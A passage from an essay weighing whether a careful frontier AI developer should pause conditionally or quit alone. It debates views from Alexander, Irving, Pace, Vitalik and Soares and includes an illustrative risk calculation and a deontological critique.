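A general stop could also come from a law or a change in the supply of chips. Nautilus describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers to stop making chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing models. A careful company could lobby for this while continuing to compete. Its wealth would help it get a hearing from legislators, but they might reasonably ask why they should restrain the industry when its most worried member wouldn't stop voluntarily.

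### Stopping on condition

In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander complains about people who attack the wrong kind of pause. The post is a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that America and China both pause, and an opponent keeps objecting that America mustn't stop alone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of a similar mistake. Irving says *Against SURA* is mostly an attack on a company stopping for good with no plan for what comes next, and that Alexander admits this deep in the post.

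Irving prefers a limited pause:

- A frontier company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller experiments on capabilities too.
- It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, so that it disrupts other work less, and refines the definition later with other companies and countries.
- It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them.
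- It resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

If the careful company stops for good, a rival that keeps going no longer has to compete, but if the company will resume later, the rival gains only a temporary advantage before the race starts again. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of resuming can be enough to make a selfish rival join the pause, unless the rival could win before the pause ends.

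A pause of this kind is also easier to survive, because the company keeps its models, its customers and most of its staff. But a participant in the discussion of a lone Anthropic pause points out that stopping all work on better models would be much more likely to hurt revenue than the company's dispute with the Pentagon was. Customers who need the best model would leave once rivals had put out a few releases, and some might not return.

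The post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues against a pause because alignment research does badly when capabilities stand still. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophy and toy experiments. That description is fair, but a company that pauses today can still study its existing models. The objection would be stronger against a ten-year pause.

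Some pauses may be too limited to achieve anything. Alexander noted in *Pause For Thought* that many people thought a six-month halt to training would be useless, because companies needed about that long to prepare their next big model anyway. The narrower version of Irving's pause, which stops only frontier training runs, has this weakness. A company could claim to have paused while it spent three months designing its next model and buying chips. It would lose very little time, so its rivals would have no good reason to be impressed.

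The condition is hard to apply. Irving warns that getting a company to promise a pause under certain conditions isn't necessarily easier than getting it to pause, because it then has to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies tend not to do. If OpenAI cancelled one large run but kept improving its models with smaller experiments, it would be unclear whether it had followed, and people at Anthropic who wanted to resume would probably say it hadn't. Plan C has the same problem, perhaps a worse one, since the leader has to guess how close its rivals' secret models are.

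A company could rely less on its own judgement by setting the terms of a pause in advance. It might pause for 90 days and extend the pause only if an outside evaluator confirms that at least two named rivals have stopped their largest training runs. Otherwise it would resume training. This is cruder than judging each case on its merits, but everyone would know what counted as rivals joining the pause, and staff couldn't change that standard when they got impatient.

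In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace argues that people worry far too much about stopping AI for too long. She writes that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little, and that humanity is unlikely to stop for an extremely long time by accident, because people won't forget about something so valuable. This argument is persuasive for a stop that includes everyone, but it applies less well to one company stopping alone, which may let a more dangerous competitor take the lead. A pause with an end date also limits that danger.

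### An example with numbers

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful developer continues, and 15 percent if it continues and actually spends its lead on safety. The risk rises to 30 percent if the developer quits and its rivals continue, and falls to 5 percent if everyone stops. If the developer pauses on the condition that others follow, and nobody does, the risk is 22 percent, because it returns to the race having lost some of its lead.

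Let p be the chance that the others stop too. Quitting then carries an average risk of 30(1 − p) + 5p, or 30 − 25p percent. For a conditional pause, the average is 22(1 − p) + 5p, or 22 − 17p. Setting these equal to 20 and 15 gives the chance of being followed that each choice needs:

| Choice | To beat simply continuing | To beat spending the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Quit for good | More than 40% | More than 60% |
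| Pause on condition | More than about 12% | More than about 41% |

With these numbers, quitting for good is hard to justify, because a 40 percent chance that every rival would follow is very optimistic. A conditional pause needs only about a 12 percent chance of being followed to beat ordinary racing, but it needs 41 percent to beat continuing if the developer would spend its lead well. The choice therefore depends heavily on the third premise. If the developer has an even chance of spending its lead well, continuing carries an average risk of 17.5 percent, and a conditional pause needs about a 26 percent chance of being followed to do better.

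The comparison leaves out the possibility that everyone stops even if the careful developer doesn't go first. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments would impose a general stop anyway. Continuing then carries an average risk of 18.5 percent, so a conditional pause is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a general stop to about 21 percent. If the developer would be a powerful advocate for a law requiring a general stop while it stayed in business, losing that influence counts against pausing.

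The same method shows why people who agree about how rivals would behave can still disagree about quitting. A pessimist might put the risk at 95 percent if the careful developer continues, 96 percent if it quits alone, and 20 percent if everyone stops. Quitting is then worthwhile if the chance that everyone follows is more than about 1.3 percent. An optimist who puts these risks at 2, 6 and 1 percent would need that chance to exceed 80 percent for quitting to be worthwhile. Alexander is far from that optimistic, but he is much closer to it than someone who expects alignment to fail whoever wins.

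The example also assumes that rivals either all stop or all carry on. If OpenAI stopped and Google didn't, the risk would be somewhere between the two extremes, and it might hardly drop at all if Google took the lead. But a pause that only made rivals spend more on safety would have some value that the table leaves out.

### Whether anyone may build it at all

Some people think it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, whatever others do, and that these calculations are therefore irrelevant. Philosophers call this kind of view deontological because it judges some acts wrong in themselves, even when they lead to better results.

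Suppose that in the example, 12 points of the 20 percent risk come from the careful developer's own AI and eight from its rivals'. If the developer quits, the risk rises to 30 percent, all of it from rivals. Someone who cares only about outcomes prefers the 20 percent risk. A strict deontologist objects to the 12 points because the developer itself would be exposing billions of people to that danger without their consent, and what others would have done doesn't excuse this.

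Zvi isn't a deontologist, but he says building such dangerous AI seems "rather deontologically evil" and rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He also rejects Alexander's comparison between working on frontier AI and merely using it, because a user adds very little to the industry's income, while a developer is trying to build the dangerous AI itself. He accepts that people sometimes have to do something a little evil when enough is at stake, but he wants them to admit it and to have a very good reason.

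This moderate version mainly shifts the burden of proof to the developer. On a plain comparison of risks, a developer may continue if the five premises are slightly more convincing than the case against them. If building the technology is wrong unless there is an excellent reason for it, the developer needs strong evidence for the premises, and some of the available evidence is thin. For example, nobody outside Anthropic knows how long its lead is, and the company has never had to decide whether to give up all of that lead.

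Alexander answers the moral charge by arguing that good people often support the lesser of two evils. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he says he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also supports the Democrats despite their faults, and stays on Twitter although he thinks it is terrible. If people try to reach an agreement and fail, he sees no reason to press the better side to give up.

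Ben Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, one country is building enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity with extinction, and a second country hurries to make the same threat first. Pace asks whether anyone would reward the militia or the second country for its good intentions.

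His examples, unlike Alexander's, show that the careful company's own project is part of the danger. Ukraine's army doesn't risk killing everyone on Earth by defending the country, and a state can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing one. But a developer of superintelligence intends to switch it on, and it could cause a disaster even if no enemy acts.

But in most of Pace's examples, someone can stop both sides. The Mexican government can arrest the second militia as well as the cartels, and obviously should. This supports a law that stops every developer, which Alexander also wants. It is less clear what the second militia should do if the government refuses to act and the cartels are about to attack. Pace's last comparison avoids this problem. He asks whether someone should stay at a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its people are nicer and slightly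 cleverer than its competitor's. Most people would probably say no, though Alexander would presumably reply that the answer depends on whether leaving makes the device less likely to go off.

Vitalik bases his objection on a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier writing, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He argues that Plan C fails this test because under it, people who believe they are good should get more power than those they distrust, and their opponents can follow the same advice. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and the crude view that America must win the race because it is America, since followers of either would speed up.

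Karnofsky replies that his rivals don't reason as he does. That may answer a claim about what would happen, but Vitalik is also making a point about self-knowledge. He suggests that in most conflicts both sides have real grounds for thinking themselves right. People who feel certain that they are the good side should therefore trust that feeling less, and favour methods that would do little harm if they were wrong. A shared pause fits that description better than getting to superintelligence first, because a mistaken winner might be impossible to correct.

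Nate Soares has long argued against building superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is unsure whether someone may build a technology that threatens everyone because they could do it more safely than their competitors. He also asks whether being paid billions of dollars for it changes the moral question. But he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

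Soares thinks Anthropic falls short of this. He says that when Cooper asked Amodei about human extinction, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon's worries had really been about Anthropic, and that Coxon disowned Amodei's account almost immediately. An executive has an especially strong duty to answer that question plainly if they believe that only a general stop would make the world safe but keep building because nobody else will stop. Answering it would be a far smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than pausing, and its rivals could gain very little from it.
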